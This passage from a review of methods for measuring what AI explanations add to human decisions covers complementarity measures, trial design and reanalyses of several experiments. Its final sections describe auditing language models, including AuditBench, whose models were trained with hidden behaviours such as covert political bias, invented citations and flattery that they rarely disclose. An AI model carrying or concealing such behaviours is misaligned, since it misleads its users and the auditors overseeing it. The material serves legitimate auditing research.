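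Participants' errors fell by about 6 points, more than the 4.6 or 2.0 that the predictions could add in theory. Participants could improve by more because they started from their uncorrected estimates, while the theoretical figures start from an ideal agent who has already corrected any consistent mistakes in those estimates, such as guessing too low for expensive houses.

The results are less certain than the intervals indicate. The intervals are as wide as they would be if all 840 decisions in the best group were independent, but only 70 people made those decisions. If some people generally benefit more than others, the true margin of error is wider.

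Above all, the researchers created the complementarity themselves by hiding the meaning of two features from people and giving those features to one of the models. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept. In most real tasks, nobody knows in advance what people are missing, so ILIV-SHAP would depend on estimates from real data. People might also have private information.

### X-ray reports and deepfake videos

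Guo, Wu and colleagues also applied the measure to two sets of real decisions. In the first, they compared their five chest X-ray models with radiologists' reports, again using blood tests to infer which patients had heart dysfunction. A program labeled each report positive, negative or uncertain. The total available value was what an ideal agent could gain from these labels and all five models' predictions together.

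Every model added at least 20 percent of this total to the radiologists' labels, and the labels added something to every model. This is a reason to try pairing radiologists with the models, and to ask what the radiologists know that the models' predictions don't reflect.

The 20 percent figure probably overstates what the models add. Radiologists write reports to describe what is visible in a scan, not to predict a blood test. Reducing a page of text to one of three labels also discards much of what the radiologist noticed, so a model can seem to add information that was already in the report.

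The deepfake analysis used better records of what people thought. In an earlier experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues, 5,524 people watched videos and estimated the chance that each was fake, in steps of 1 percent. They then saw the prediction of an AI that was right about 65 percent of the time, and could change their answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues compared the information in these answers with all the information in the three sets of decisions and seven hand-labelled features, such as blurriness or a flickering face.

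| Decisions | Share of the available information value |
|---|---|
| People alone | About 15% |
| People with the AI's prediction | About 30% |
| AI alone | About 65% |

Seeing the prediction doubled the value of people's answers, but their answers still captured less than half of the information in the prediction. Overconfidence alone does not explain this loss, because the figures are calculated for an ideal agent who makes the best possible use of each answer. All three figures are shares of the information in the labels and decisions, and they would be smaller if the total included the additional information in the videos.

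The results for individual features can guide a designer. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved people's decisions more than the AI's, so people were missing a clue that the AI had largely used. Knowing whether a person with dark skin was present would have improved the AI's decisions more than people's, which suggests that people relied on this information more than the AI did. Seeing the AI's prediction slightly reduced the unused value of the flicker and barely changed that of the other features. Participants seem to have moved towards the AI's answer without learning what it was based on. An explanation that points out the flicker would be sensible to test next, although the analysis can't show whether people would use it.

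### Starting from errors instead of information

A simpler approach counts mistakes and needs no ideal agent. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with 25 cases. The AI gets 13 wrong and the human gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both miss. A team that always picked the right answer when either had it would make 5 errors, 8 fewer than the AI alone. The paper calls these 8 cases the inherent complementarity potential. The other 5 are the collaborative potential, because the team could solve them only by reaching an answer that neither had reached alone. The total potential, 13, is the number of errors made by the better of the two.

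They then measure how much of this potential a team achieves. Suppose the team makes 9 errors. It gets right 3 of the 8 cases that only the human had right and 3 of the 5 that both had wrong, but it gets wrong 2 that the AI had right. The team therefore makes 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 fewer errors than the AI alone.

Hemmer and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments. In one, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses with the help of an AI that couldn't see photographs. Seeing a photograph raised the inherent potential from about $43,000 to $62,000 per house, and the share people achieved rose from 34 to 45 percent. Their final estimates were off by $148,009 on average, compared with $163,080 for the AI alone.

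In the other, 144 people classified 15 distorted images with one of two AI models. Both models got 4 of the 15 wrong, but the researchers had trained one to do well on images that people find hard. Teams misclassified 24.7 percent of images with the ordinary model and 14.6 percent with the specially trained one. As in the experiment by Guo, Wu and colleagues, two equally accurate models were not equally useful. The complementarity was again partly built in, because the researchers chose images on which the two models made different mistakes. Over the whole test set, the specially trained model was less accurate than the ordinary one.

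Counting errors works well for images, which have a definite right answer that someone could in principle see, but it can be badly misleading when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the doctors who act on the test work with an AI that makes the best use of both features. The AI is wrong for 22.5 percent of patients. The doctors disagree with it only on patients who have a positive test and no symptom, and they are right for 40 percent of those, or 10 percent of all patients. The inherent potential is therefore 0.10 and the total potential 0.225. But the real scope for beating the AI is zero, because nobody can tell from the features which patients in that group are ill, so the best policy is to follow the AI every time.

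The human-complementary value is 0.05 in the same example because it measures how much the doctors could improve on their own decisions. To find out whether the team could beat the AI, an evaluator can instead calculate what the doctors' decisions add to the AI's predictions, R(A^H, Ŷ) − R(Ŷ), which is correctly zero here. Complementarity potential is still a useful quick check, since it requires only the outcomes and a record of both sets of decisions. If people and the AI make all the same mistakes, the inherent potential is zero and choosing between their answers can't help.

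*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) also starts from errors, and derives conditions for complementarity from how often people and the AI correct each other's mistakes. If a team always accepts an answer on which the person and the AI agree, it is more accurate than the AI alone exactly when people correct more of the AI's wrong answers than they replace right ones with wrong ones. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which an AI that is much more accurate than the people using it can discourage them from making the corrections the team needs.

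*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) studied forecasting, where outcomes are inherently uncertain. It found that complementarity depends on both a model's accuracy and how strongly its errors correlate with people's. Current models did not naturally meet the conditions for complementarity on real-world forecasting benchmarks, and prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's had little effect. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a more accurate model, or one prompted to make different errors, will add to what users know, and has to compare the model's decisions with the users' on the same cases.

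## Running the trial that measures the effect on people

An evaluator can calculate the theoretic and human-complementary values before anyone sees an explanation. To learn what people actually gain from one, she has to run an experiment. The behavioural value is people's average score with the explanation minus their average score in the same setting without it:

behavioural value = B(with the explanation) − B(without it)

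B is the average score of real people. "The same setting" means that both groups get the same cases, predictions, instructions and pay. If physicians are right for 74 percent of patients when they see a model's prediction and 76 percent when they also see a heatmap, the heatmap's behavioural value is 0.02.

Unlike the theoretic value, the behavioural value can be negative. In the two-feature example, doctors who go by the test result are right 72.5 percent of the time. If an explanation highlights the symptom and they start going by that instead, their accuracy falls to 67.5 percent, so the behavioural value is −0.05. An ideal agent who combined the same highlight with the doctors' original decisions would have gained 0.05.

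The behavioural value can also exceed the theoretic value, which is 0.20 in this example. Doctors who see only the two features can average at most 77.5 percent, so if they start at or above the prior-only score of 57.5 percent, they can gain at most 20 points. But doctors who start at 50 percent, perhaps because they misunderstand what the test means, and reach 75 percent with an explanation gain 25 points. If the 77.5 percent ceiling is correct, a gain above 20 points means that people started below the prior-only score, so the evaluator should find out what was going wrong without the explanation.

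### The arms and what each comparison isolates

An arm is a group of participants who all see the same kind of display. Measuring the behavioural value requires only two arms, one that sees the prediction alone and one that sees the prediction with the explanation. Adding a few more arms makes the result much easier to interpret.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Prediction, minus human alone | The effect of the prediction |
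| Prediction and explanation, minus prediction | The behavioural value of the explanation |
| Prediction and explanation, minus prediction and meaningless explanation | The effect of the explanation's content |
| Prediction and meaningless explanation, minus prediction | The effect of seeing any explanation at all |
| Prediction and explanation, minus the better of human alone and AI alone | Complementarity |

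The meaningless explanation works like the placebo in a drug trial. It should look like the real one, for example by highlighting the same number of words chosen at random. The behavioural value is the sum of the effect of the content and the effect of seeing any explanation. But participants may notice that the highlights are nonsense and lose trust in the AI, which would make the real explanation look better than it is. The meaningless explanation should be used only in experiments with past cases, since no hospital should show its clinicians random highlights for patients they are treating.

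The AI-alone arm requires no participants, but the evaluator has to score the AI on the same cases the participants saw. An AI that is right 90 percent of the time in general may be right on only 75 percent of a small or deliberately difficult sample.

The most common mistake is to compare people who have the prediction and the explanation with people who have no help. This credits the explanation with the prediction's effect. A subtler mistake is to leave something useful out of the arm that gets the prediction without the explanation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed participants the model's confidence in every arm that had a prediction, because most models can supply a confidence score and it is a much simpler aid than an explanation. An explanation may not be worth building if it helps only people who lack this score.

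### Assigning people, cases and order

The evaluator should assign participants to arms at random. If clinicians could choose their arm, the most skilled might all pick the one with explanations, and their skill would look like an effect of the explanations.

A researcher can assign each participant to one arm or to several, with different cases in each. The second design needs fewer people because it compares each participant's results across arms. In their experiment with *ComplLLM*, Guo and colleagues asked each of 232 online participants to judge 28 conversations between people and a language model. They estimated accuracy under each kind of assistance with a hierarchical model, a statistical model that accounts for differences in ability between participants.

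People who work in more than one arm of the trial can carry over what they learned in an earlier one. A radiologist who learns from heatmaps that a model reacts to pacemakers will still know this when the heatmaps are gone, so the explanation will seem to add less than it did. Randomizing the order of the arms spreads the problem evenly but doesn't remove it. One check is to compare results from only the first arm each person worked in.

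Many studies have people answer, show them the AI's advice, and let them revise, as in the house-price experiment. This also records the pre-explanation decisions that the human-complementary value requires. But people may improve just by looking again, or stick to an answer they have already given, so both arms need the same steps in the same order. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three successive conditions. They were right for 82.5 percent of scans without AI, 87.7 percent with a prediction, and 88.5 percent with a prediction and a map of the image regions behind it. The final 0.8-point gain was not significant, and because the map came last, it also includes any effects of practice or tiredness.

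The timing of the AI's opinion can also matter. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and co-workers in which physicians received an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI did not do clearly better than the AI alone. An evaluator should copy the order the hospital plans to use, since an explanation may affect someone differently once they have committed to a diagnosis.

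Discarding participants after assignment can undo the randomization. Bansal and colleagues screened people before assigning them, which is safe, but later removed workers who typically spent less than two seconds on a review. Some participants said the highlights helped them read faster, so this rule could have removed more people from the explanation arms. Those arms ended with 93 to 101 people each, so any bias was probably small. It is safest to also report the result with everyone included.

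### How many people and cases

Most explanations have small effects, and small effects require large trials. If each person works in one arm, a common approximation is

people per arm ≈ 16 × (standard deviation of people's scores / gain)²

If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a trial needs 64 people per arm to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result when the real gain is 5 points. It needs about 180 per arm for a gain of 3 points and 1,600 for a gain of 1 point. The average effect in Haag's meta-analysis, 0.09 standard deviations, would require almost 2,000 per arm. Trials with professionals are far smaller. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* compared the right arms (no AI, plain AI and AI with explanations) but had only eight clinicians. It found a slight improvement that was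 not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a gain that mattered.

Giving each person more cases reduces the effect of luck on their score. If someone's true accuracy is 80 percent, their score has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points over 20 cases and 6 over 50. However, extra answers from the same people are less informative than answers from more people. If 80 people judge 20 cases each, and 5 percent of the variation in their answers comes from lasting differences between people, the 1,600 answers give only as much information as about 820 independent ones.

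The cases in a trial are a sample, just as the participants are. If a trial has 50 cases and the AI is right on 84 percent of them, researchers can observe how people handle its mistakes in only eight cases. Adding participants makes the result for those eight cases more precise, but it doesn't show whether people would handle other mistakes the same way.

### Who takes part, and what they are paid for

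Online workers make large samples affordable. Bansal and colleagues paid an average of $3.35 for 13 minutes, and at that rate an arm of 100 people costs about $335. But explanations may affect experts differently. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a 2026 experiment on skin disease found that every kind of explanation made non-experts more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Deferring makes sense for someone who knows less than the AI, but could be a mistake for a dermatologist. Trials with online workers can reveal whether a display is confusing or whether people accept whatever it highlights, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the system still needs to test it with its own clinicians.

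The evaluator should pay participants according to the score she will analyse. If the score is accuracy, she can pay a fixed amount for each right answer. For the biopsy score with ε = 0.1, she could pay 10 cents for a biopsy that finds the disease, nothing for a needless one, and 1 cent for no biopsy. The money may matter little to a consultant, but participants also learn from the payments how bad each mistake is.

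Bansal and colleagues paid participants 5 cents per right answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90 percent or a dollar for accuracy above 95 percent. They fixed the AI's accuracy at 84 percent, so nobody could earn a bonus by copying it. Bonus thresholds like these do little harm when people choose between two answers, because choosing the likelier answer is usually the better strategy with or without them. If participants reported probabilities instead, the thresholds could reward them for exaggerating their confidence.

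### Fake hotel reviews, from the original design to the reanalysis

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports one of the few experiments that had all five arms. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The dataset held 800 genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and 800 that online workers were paid to invent. The AI was a simple model that added up a weight for each word. The researchers trained it on 80 percent of the reviews, and it classified 87 percent of the other 320 correctly.

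Each arm had 80 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Every worker saw three practice reviews with answers, then judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights, while the random heatmap shaded ten words chosen by chance. A third kind of explanation showed the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one.

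People with no help were right 51.1 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Explanations without a prediction helped slightly, but Lai and Tan suspect that this small gain came from the practice reviews. One participant noticed that the fake practice review was full of highlighted "my"s and looked for the same pattern afterwards. Showing the prediction alone raised accuracy to 61.9 percent.

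Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment to obtain behavioural values. The intervals below are approximations based on 1,600 answers per arm, treated as independent.

| Added to the prediction | Accuracy | Behavioural value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 72.5% | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | 69.7% | 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | About 69% | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.10 |

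If 5 percent of the variation in answers comes from differences between workers, the true intervals are about 40 percent wider, but the intervals for all three gains are still entirely above zero.

The explanations had plenty of room to improve decisions. About half of the reviews were fake, so the prior-only score is about 50 percent. The AI used only the text, so the ceiling for the text must be at least the AI's 87 percent, and the theoretic value at least 0.37. People who saw the prediction alone were right 61.9 percent of the time. Because real and fake reviews were about equally common and people had only two possible answers, an ideal agent who saw only a person's answer could do no better than repeat it. The human-complementary value was therefore at least 0.87 − 0.619, or 0.25. The heatmap achieved at most two fifths of that.

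### Where the gain came from

The random heatmap contained no information about the reviews, yet it produced about 70 percent of the real heatmap's gain. The remaining 0.03 of the gain has an interval from roughly zero to 0.06, which widens to −0.01 to 0.07 after allowing for differences between workers. The content of the real heatmap may have helped a little, but most of the gain came from seeing highlights of any kind.

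The likely reason is that highlights made people agree with the AI more often. This group agreed with it on 78.7 percent of reviews with the real heatmap and 73.4 percent with the random one. Someone who agreed with the AI on a random 78.7 percent of reviews, without reading any, would be right 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2 percent of the time. The people who read the reviews with the real heatmap were right 72.5 percent of the time.

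Lai and Tan take the higher agreement with the real heatmap as evidence that people learned something from the weights, beyond a placebo effect. The real heatmap was more persuasive, but the published accuracy and agreement figures imply that people who saw it agreed with about 79 percent of the AI's right predictions and 74 percent of its wrong ones. People who saw the random heatmap agreed with about 74 and 67 percent. So the real heatmap seems to have increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, and there is little sign that it helped people tell the two apart.

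A short formula shows why this still raised accuracy. If a task has two possible answers and the AI is right with frequency q, then

behavioural value = q × (rise in agreement when the AI is right) − (1 − q) × (rise in agreement when it is wrong)

If the AI is right in 87% of cases (q = 0.87), an explanation that raises agreement with it by 10 points, both when it is right and when it is wrong, adds 8.7 − 1.3 = 7.4 points to accuracy. With q = 0.5 the same explanation adds nothing, and with q = 0.4 it lowers accuracy by 2 points. An explanation that only persuades people to agree can therefore improve decisions in a trial with a good AI and worsen them if the same AI is wrong more than half the time on unfamiliar patients. To detect this risk, the evaluator should always report results separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong.

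Fok and Weld are wary of this kind of gain. If an explanation only makes people follow an AI that is more accurate than they are, it would be simpler to let the AI decide. Here, that would have raised accuracy to 87 percent, well above any arm that included a human.

### The choice of control arm

The behavioural values in the reanalysis match the differences from the arm that saw the prediction alone. The same heatmap looks very different against the other arms:

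| Compared with | Accuracy of that arm | Apparent gain from the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% | +21.4 points |
| Prediction | 61.9% | +10.6 points |
| Prediction and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% | −2.1 points |

The prediction alone is the correct control for the heatmap, because neither group was told the AI's accuracy. Without that information, participants couldn't work out how far to trust the AI, and a single sentence stating its accuracy helped at least as much as the heatmap did. But a hospital would normally tell its clinicians how accurate a model is, so it needs to know whether adding a heatmap helps them further. No arm of the experiment tested this by giving participants both the accuracy and the heatmap.

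The statement worked partly by prompting people to follow the AI, even when the stated accuracy was low. In a further test, Lai and Tan falsely told participants that the AI was only 50 percent accurate. These participants were still significantly more accurate than those who had heard nothing about its accuracy, because they followed the AI more. Most of this effect disappeared when the statement added that the AI was right 5 out of 10 times. An evaluator who states the AI's accuracy in every arm should therefore check that participants understand the number.

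### Beer reviews and an AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment to remove the advantage of just following the AI. They chose 50 beer reviews on which the AI was right 84 percent of the time, about as often as people were, and asked participants whether each review was positive or negative. They repeated the experiment with book reviews and with 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. In total, 1,626 people took part, about 100 in each arm.

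Every arm with AI help showed the AI's prediction and confidence. One version of the explanation highlighted the words that most supported the predicted answer, and another also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer. An adaptive version showed both kinds of highlight only when the AI was less confident than usual. For the reviews, one of the researchers also highlighted phrases by hand, to see whether better highlights would help.

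On the beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time alone and 89 percent of the time when they saw the AI's prediction and confidence, so the human-AI team achieved complementarity without an explanation. With the words behind the prediction highlighted, accuracy was 88 percent. The change from adding highlights has a 95 percent interval of about −2.5 to +0.5 points, based on the spread of participants' scores. Guo and colleagues likewise found behavioural values near zero or slightly negative in their reanalysis.

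This null result is more informative than most because the interval rules out a gain of more than about half a point for these workers and reviews. A trial with eight clinicians is too small to rule out much. Participants also learned the correct answer after every review, so a lack of feedback can't explain the result.

The confidence score helps explain why the highlights had so little to add. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was more confident, and on 18 of the other 25. Someone who followed the AI on the first group and judged the second herself, with the usual 82 percent accuracy, would be right (96 + 82) / 2 = 89 percent of the time, the same accuracy that participants achieved.

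The average also hides effects in opposite directions. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, highlighting the case for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If people's agreement rises by 1 point when the AI is right and by 10 points when it is wrong, the formula gives a change in overall accuracy of 0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 10 ≈ −0.8 points. Persuasion could raise accuracy more in the hotel experiment because participants there often rejected correct predictions, while the beer participants already accepted most of them.

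On the book reviews, the same kind of highlight raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong, though this result depends on only eight wrong predictions. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found these mistakes obvious and learned to rely on the AI less. One participant stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers. All participants saw the reviews in the same order, which keeps the comparison between arms fair, but an early run of mistakes could have made everyone more suspicious. Giving each participant a different order would have shown how much this mattered.

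More people called the explanations useful when the researcher, rather than the AI, had chosen the highlighted phrases (53 percent compared with 38 percent on beer reviews), but their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

### Comparing the gains with a ceiling from grouped reviews

The bounds for the beer reviews follow the same reasoning as those for the hotel reviews. The AI's false alarms and misses were equally frequent, which implies that half of the reviews were positive and that the prior-only score is 50 percent. People averaged 89 percent using only the text and information computed from it, so the ceiling is at least 89 percent.

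| | Fake hotel reviews | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | At least 0.37 | At least 0.39 |
| Accuracy with the prediction but no explanation | 61.9% | 89% |
| Human-complementary value | At least 0.25 | At most 0.11 |
| Behavioural value | 0.10 for the heatmap | About −0.01 for highlights of the predicted answer |

The theoretic values are similar in the two experiments, but the beer participants had much less left to gain. An evaluator who looked only at the theoretic values would have expected explanations to be able to improve decisions by about the same amount in both.

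Guo and colleagues estimated their ceilings by grouping similar reviews, while the participants had read the original texts. For the hotel reviews, this difference hardly affects the conclusion, because the AI's accuracy alone shows that people had a lot to gain. For the beer reviews, it could change the conclusion. If the groups captured nothing beyond the AI's prediction, the calculated ceiling would be 84 percent, five points below what people achieved. Adding people's decisions to the grouped features would raise it to about 89 percent, since an ideal agent would side with people when they and the AI disagreed. The human-complementary value would then be about zero, and the evaluator might conclude that people had nothing left to gain. But Bansal and colleagues had deliberately chosen unambiguous reviews, so a careful reader could get nearly all of them right, and the true value is probably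 close to 0.11. If so, the highlights failed to help people with reviews they could have judged correctly.

Fifty reviews are also very few for estimating a ceiling. The file of decisions is long only because about 100 people in each arm judged every review. An evaluator has to split the data by review, because a random split would put the same reviews in both halves, and her test score would then reflect whatever was memorized about them in training.

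In the hotel analysis, the ceiling also describes reconstructed explanations rather than the ones people saw. The dataset did not include the original explanations, so Guo and colleagues generated new ones from Lai and Tan's instructions. The behavioural values are unaffected because they come from the original participants. But the new random heatmaps must have highlighted different words, so any value calculated for a particular explanation applies only to the reconstructed version. Researchers can prevent this problem by saving exactly what each participant saw.

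### Recent trials with doctors and language models

Language models make it harder to hold the setting constant, because asking for an explanation can change the answer, as it did in the radiologist experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. In other ways that trial was more realistic than most, because the radiologists averaged 13.6 years of experience and typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

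The four groups had about 25 radiologists each. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step reasoning could be anything from small to very large. LMU Klinikum (2026), where some of the researchers work, made a stronger claim than the trial supports when it announced that AI helps above all when its suggestions come with an explanation of its reasoning. A cleaner test would generate the reasoning and the diagnosis together, then show half of the radiologists both and the other half only the diagnosis.

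*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) stud­ies the effect of citing sources as an explanation. The system, CORA, answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw CORA's answer with its citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

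The 11.8 points are the combined effect of CORA's answer, its citations and a second look at the question. No physician saw the answer without the citations, so the citations' own effect on physicians' decisions is unknown. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5 percent of the time on the same questions, about five points more than the physicians who used it.

The physicians also rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and the ratings were closely related to what they did next:

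| Situation | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

This looks like the pattern in the beer reviews, where support for the AI's answer made people follow it, right or wrong. Chanda and colleagues conclude that citations create a safety risk when they appear to support a wrong answer. That is plausible, but the researchers did not assign the ratings at random, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support in its sources, even though she was told to judge the two separately.

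A randomized version would be simple to run. All the physicians would see the same answers from CORA. A third would see them without citations, a third with the real citations, and a third with genuine passages on the same disease that are irrelevant to the question. The difference between the first two groups would measure the behavioural value of the citations. Comparing the third group with the other two would show how much of that value comes from the content of the sources and how much from the mere presence of citations.

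## Testing explanations of a model's internals

An auditor makes decisions about the model itself, rather than about a patient, a review or a house as in the earlier examples. Before a company releases a language model, she might have to find out whether it learned to insult or flatter people. Explanations of the model's internals seem well suited to this, and an evaluator can measure their value at the same three levels as before.

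### An audit of two models

Guo and colleagues tested their framework on an audit of this kind. They trained one small language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test prompt, they picked one of the models at random and had it continue the text. The auditor saw the prompt and the continuation, and scored a point for correctly saying whether the model had been trained on toxic comments.

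The explanation showed the auditor between one and five of the most important features from a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had 8,192 features, each with a description in words.

In theory, three features were enough. The theoretic value of the list rose up to the third feature and then levelled off. An ideal agent who saw only those three would miss about 4 percent of the total value. The measured gains followed a different pattern:

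| Features shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The last three gains have margins of error of about 0.01, so they are clearly above zero. They also can't come from the auditor becoming more suspicious of both models. If the two models are equally common, flagging both more often gains nothing, and a gain of 0.04 means flags rose by 8 percentage points more for the toxic model than for the other. The fourth and fifth features gave an ideal agent almost no new information but still helped this auditor, perhaps because repetition helps a reader who misses things the first time. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor left much of the information unused, and suggest training as a remedy.

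The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, and no human took part. Qwen also wrote the descriptions of the features, after reading texts that activated each one. The gains therefore measure how well Qwen uses its own descriptions. A person might find the same descriptions vague or notice something that Qwen overlooked. The margins of error reflect the number of prompts. They don't measure how much auditors differ, because the trial in effect had one participant. The features could supply more than half of the "human-complementary" value, but this too is the value that Qwen's verdicts missed.

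Qwen's instructions also fell short of the standard that Hullman sets for human studies. They left out the base rate and the scoring rule, and they asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful", which differs slightly from the question used for scoring. Only the version with features introduced Qwen as a security analyst. That difference probably mattered little, since Qwen gained nothing when it got the same introduction with one feature.

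A larger limitation is that the test used only two models, one toxic and one clean. Any accidental difference between them would help the features tell them apart, however many prompts the test used. Showing that such features reveal toxic training in general would take many models of each kind, with some kept aside for the final test.

The test also required a verdict after a single prompt, whereas a real auditor can try hundreds on the same model. Suppose an auditor's verdict on a single prompt is right 50 percent of the time without features and 54 percent with them, whichever model is running. If her errors are independent and she takes the majority verdict over 101 prompts, her accuracy stays at 50 percent without features but rises to 79 percent with them. But if the features raise her accuracy on one prompt from 60 to 70 percent, the majority verdict only improves from 98 to nearly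 100 percent. The same explanation can therefore raise accuracy by much more or much less in a full audit than in a test with one prompt.

### When a look inside adds information

The proof that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent doesn't apply to this audit. The proof holds only if the explanation is a fixed function of the input and output, which the agent already has. A heatmap for an X-ray model meets this condition because the agent knows which model is running. The auditor is still trying to find that out. Two models can give the same reply to the same prompt while different features are active inside them, so those features help her tell the models apart.

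Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 replies, half from a toxic model and half from a clean one. The toxic model writes something offensive in 20 percent of its replies, and the clean model never does. A feature for insults is active in 75 percent of the toxic model's harmless replies and 10 percent of the clean model's.

| What the auditor sees | From the toxic model | From the clean model | Best verdict |
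|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive reply | 100 | 0 | Toxic |
| Harmless reply, feature active | 300 | 50 | Toxic |
| Harmless reply, feature inactive | 100 | 450 | Clean |

An ideal agent who sees just the replies should call the model toxic only when the reply is offensive, and she will be right 60 percent of the time. If she also sees the feature, she will be right 85 percent of the time. According to the proof, her accuracy should have stayed at 60 percent.

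The proof also applies if the agent has the model's weights, the numbers that determine everything it computes, because she could work out the features herself. Whether an explanation can add information therefore depends on the auditor's access to the model. An outside auditor who can only chat with the model may learn something new from its features, but for a developer who has the weights, the features can only make existing information easier to use.

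This also affects the ceiling. Guo and colleagues define the theoretic value as R(X) − R(∅), and in their audit X is the prompt. But they assigned the models to prompts at random, so a prompt alone gives no information about which model is running, and the theoretic value would be zero by this definition. Their estimate isn't zero because their procedure sorts cases by output and explanation before dividing them further by features of the input. With X-rays, that ordering prevented an explanation from appearing to contain more information than the scan. In the audit, it means the ceiling includes the explanation's information, so a more revealing explanation could raise the ceiling, which is no longer the same for every explanation of the task. The 4 percent gap may also be an underestimate, since sorting by explanation first leaves few groups in which the prompt and the continuation could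 add information.

Hullman argues that an explanation can at best reveal information already contained in a model's inputs and outputs, so the task sets an upper limit on what any method can add. This is true for the X-ray model, but it holds for an audit only if the model's internals count as inputs.

An ideal agent might still not need the features, because she would know exactly how likely each model is to write any continuation. Comparing those likelihoods over a paragraph or two of text could be enough to identify the model. Real auditors rarely have a clean copy of the model to compare, so the features may be more useful to them than to her.

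### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* mainly to fix the lack of models. The benchmark, released in February 2026, has 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely discloses when asked. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four models, which the researchers trained in different ways.

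An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then listed ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess to be right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts at each model in each condition.

Some tools need no access to the model's internals. With text completion, the model continues text outside the chat format. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and with prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. Each of these three tools came in one version where the investigator wrote every prompt itself and another where a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

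| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with the investigator's own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

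Tools that read or alter the model's internals did worse than the tools with a helper. In the group of models easiest to audit, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but in two other groups they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in any group, though they helped with particular behaviours. In one set of models, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder added. The autoencoder's features related to government and regulation, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias showed. With two of the helper tools, the investigator found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts.

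The number and variety of prompts may account for much of the helper tools' advantage. The tools tried far more prompts, and the same three methods added nothing without a helper. No condition gave the investigator a helper for ordinary chat questions, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from the way the tools sample the model.

The scoring makes the success rates hard to interpret in another way. Someone who knew the 14 behaviours, and that they were equally common, could name ten of them without looking at the model and be right 71 percent of the time. No tool reached this prior-only score. In most studies, this would mean that participants lacked basic information about the task. Here the researchers had good reason to withhold the list, because a real auditor has no list of possible faults. But without a list there is no joint distribution over faults and evidence, so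 nobody can calculate a ceiling for the open-ended task. The success rates can rank tools, but they can't show how close the investigator came to the best possible result.

AuditBench also doesn't penalize wrong guesses, and every model in it had a hidden behavior. It therefore doesn't measure how often the same investigator would flag a harmless model, which a company would want to know when deciding whether to release a model.

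### Why good evidence often failed to help

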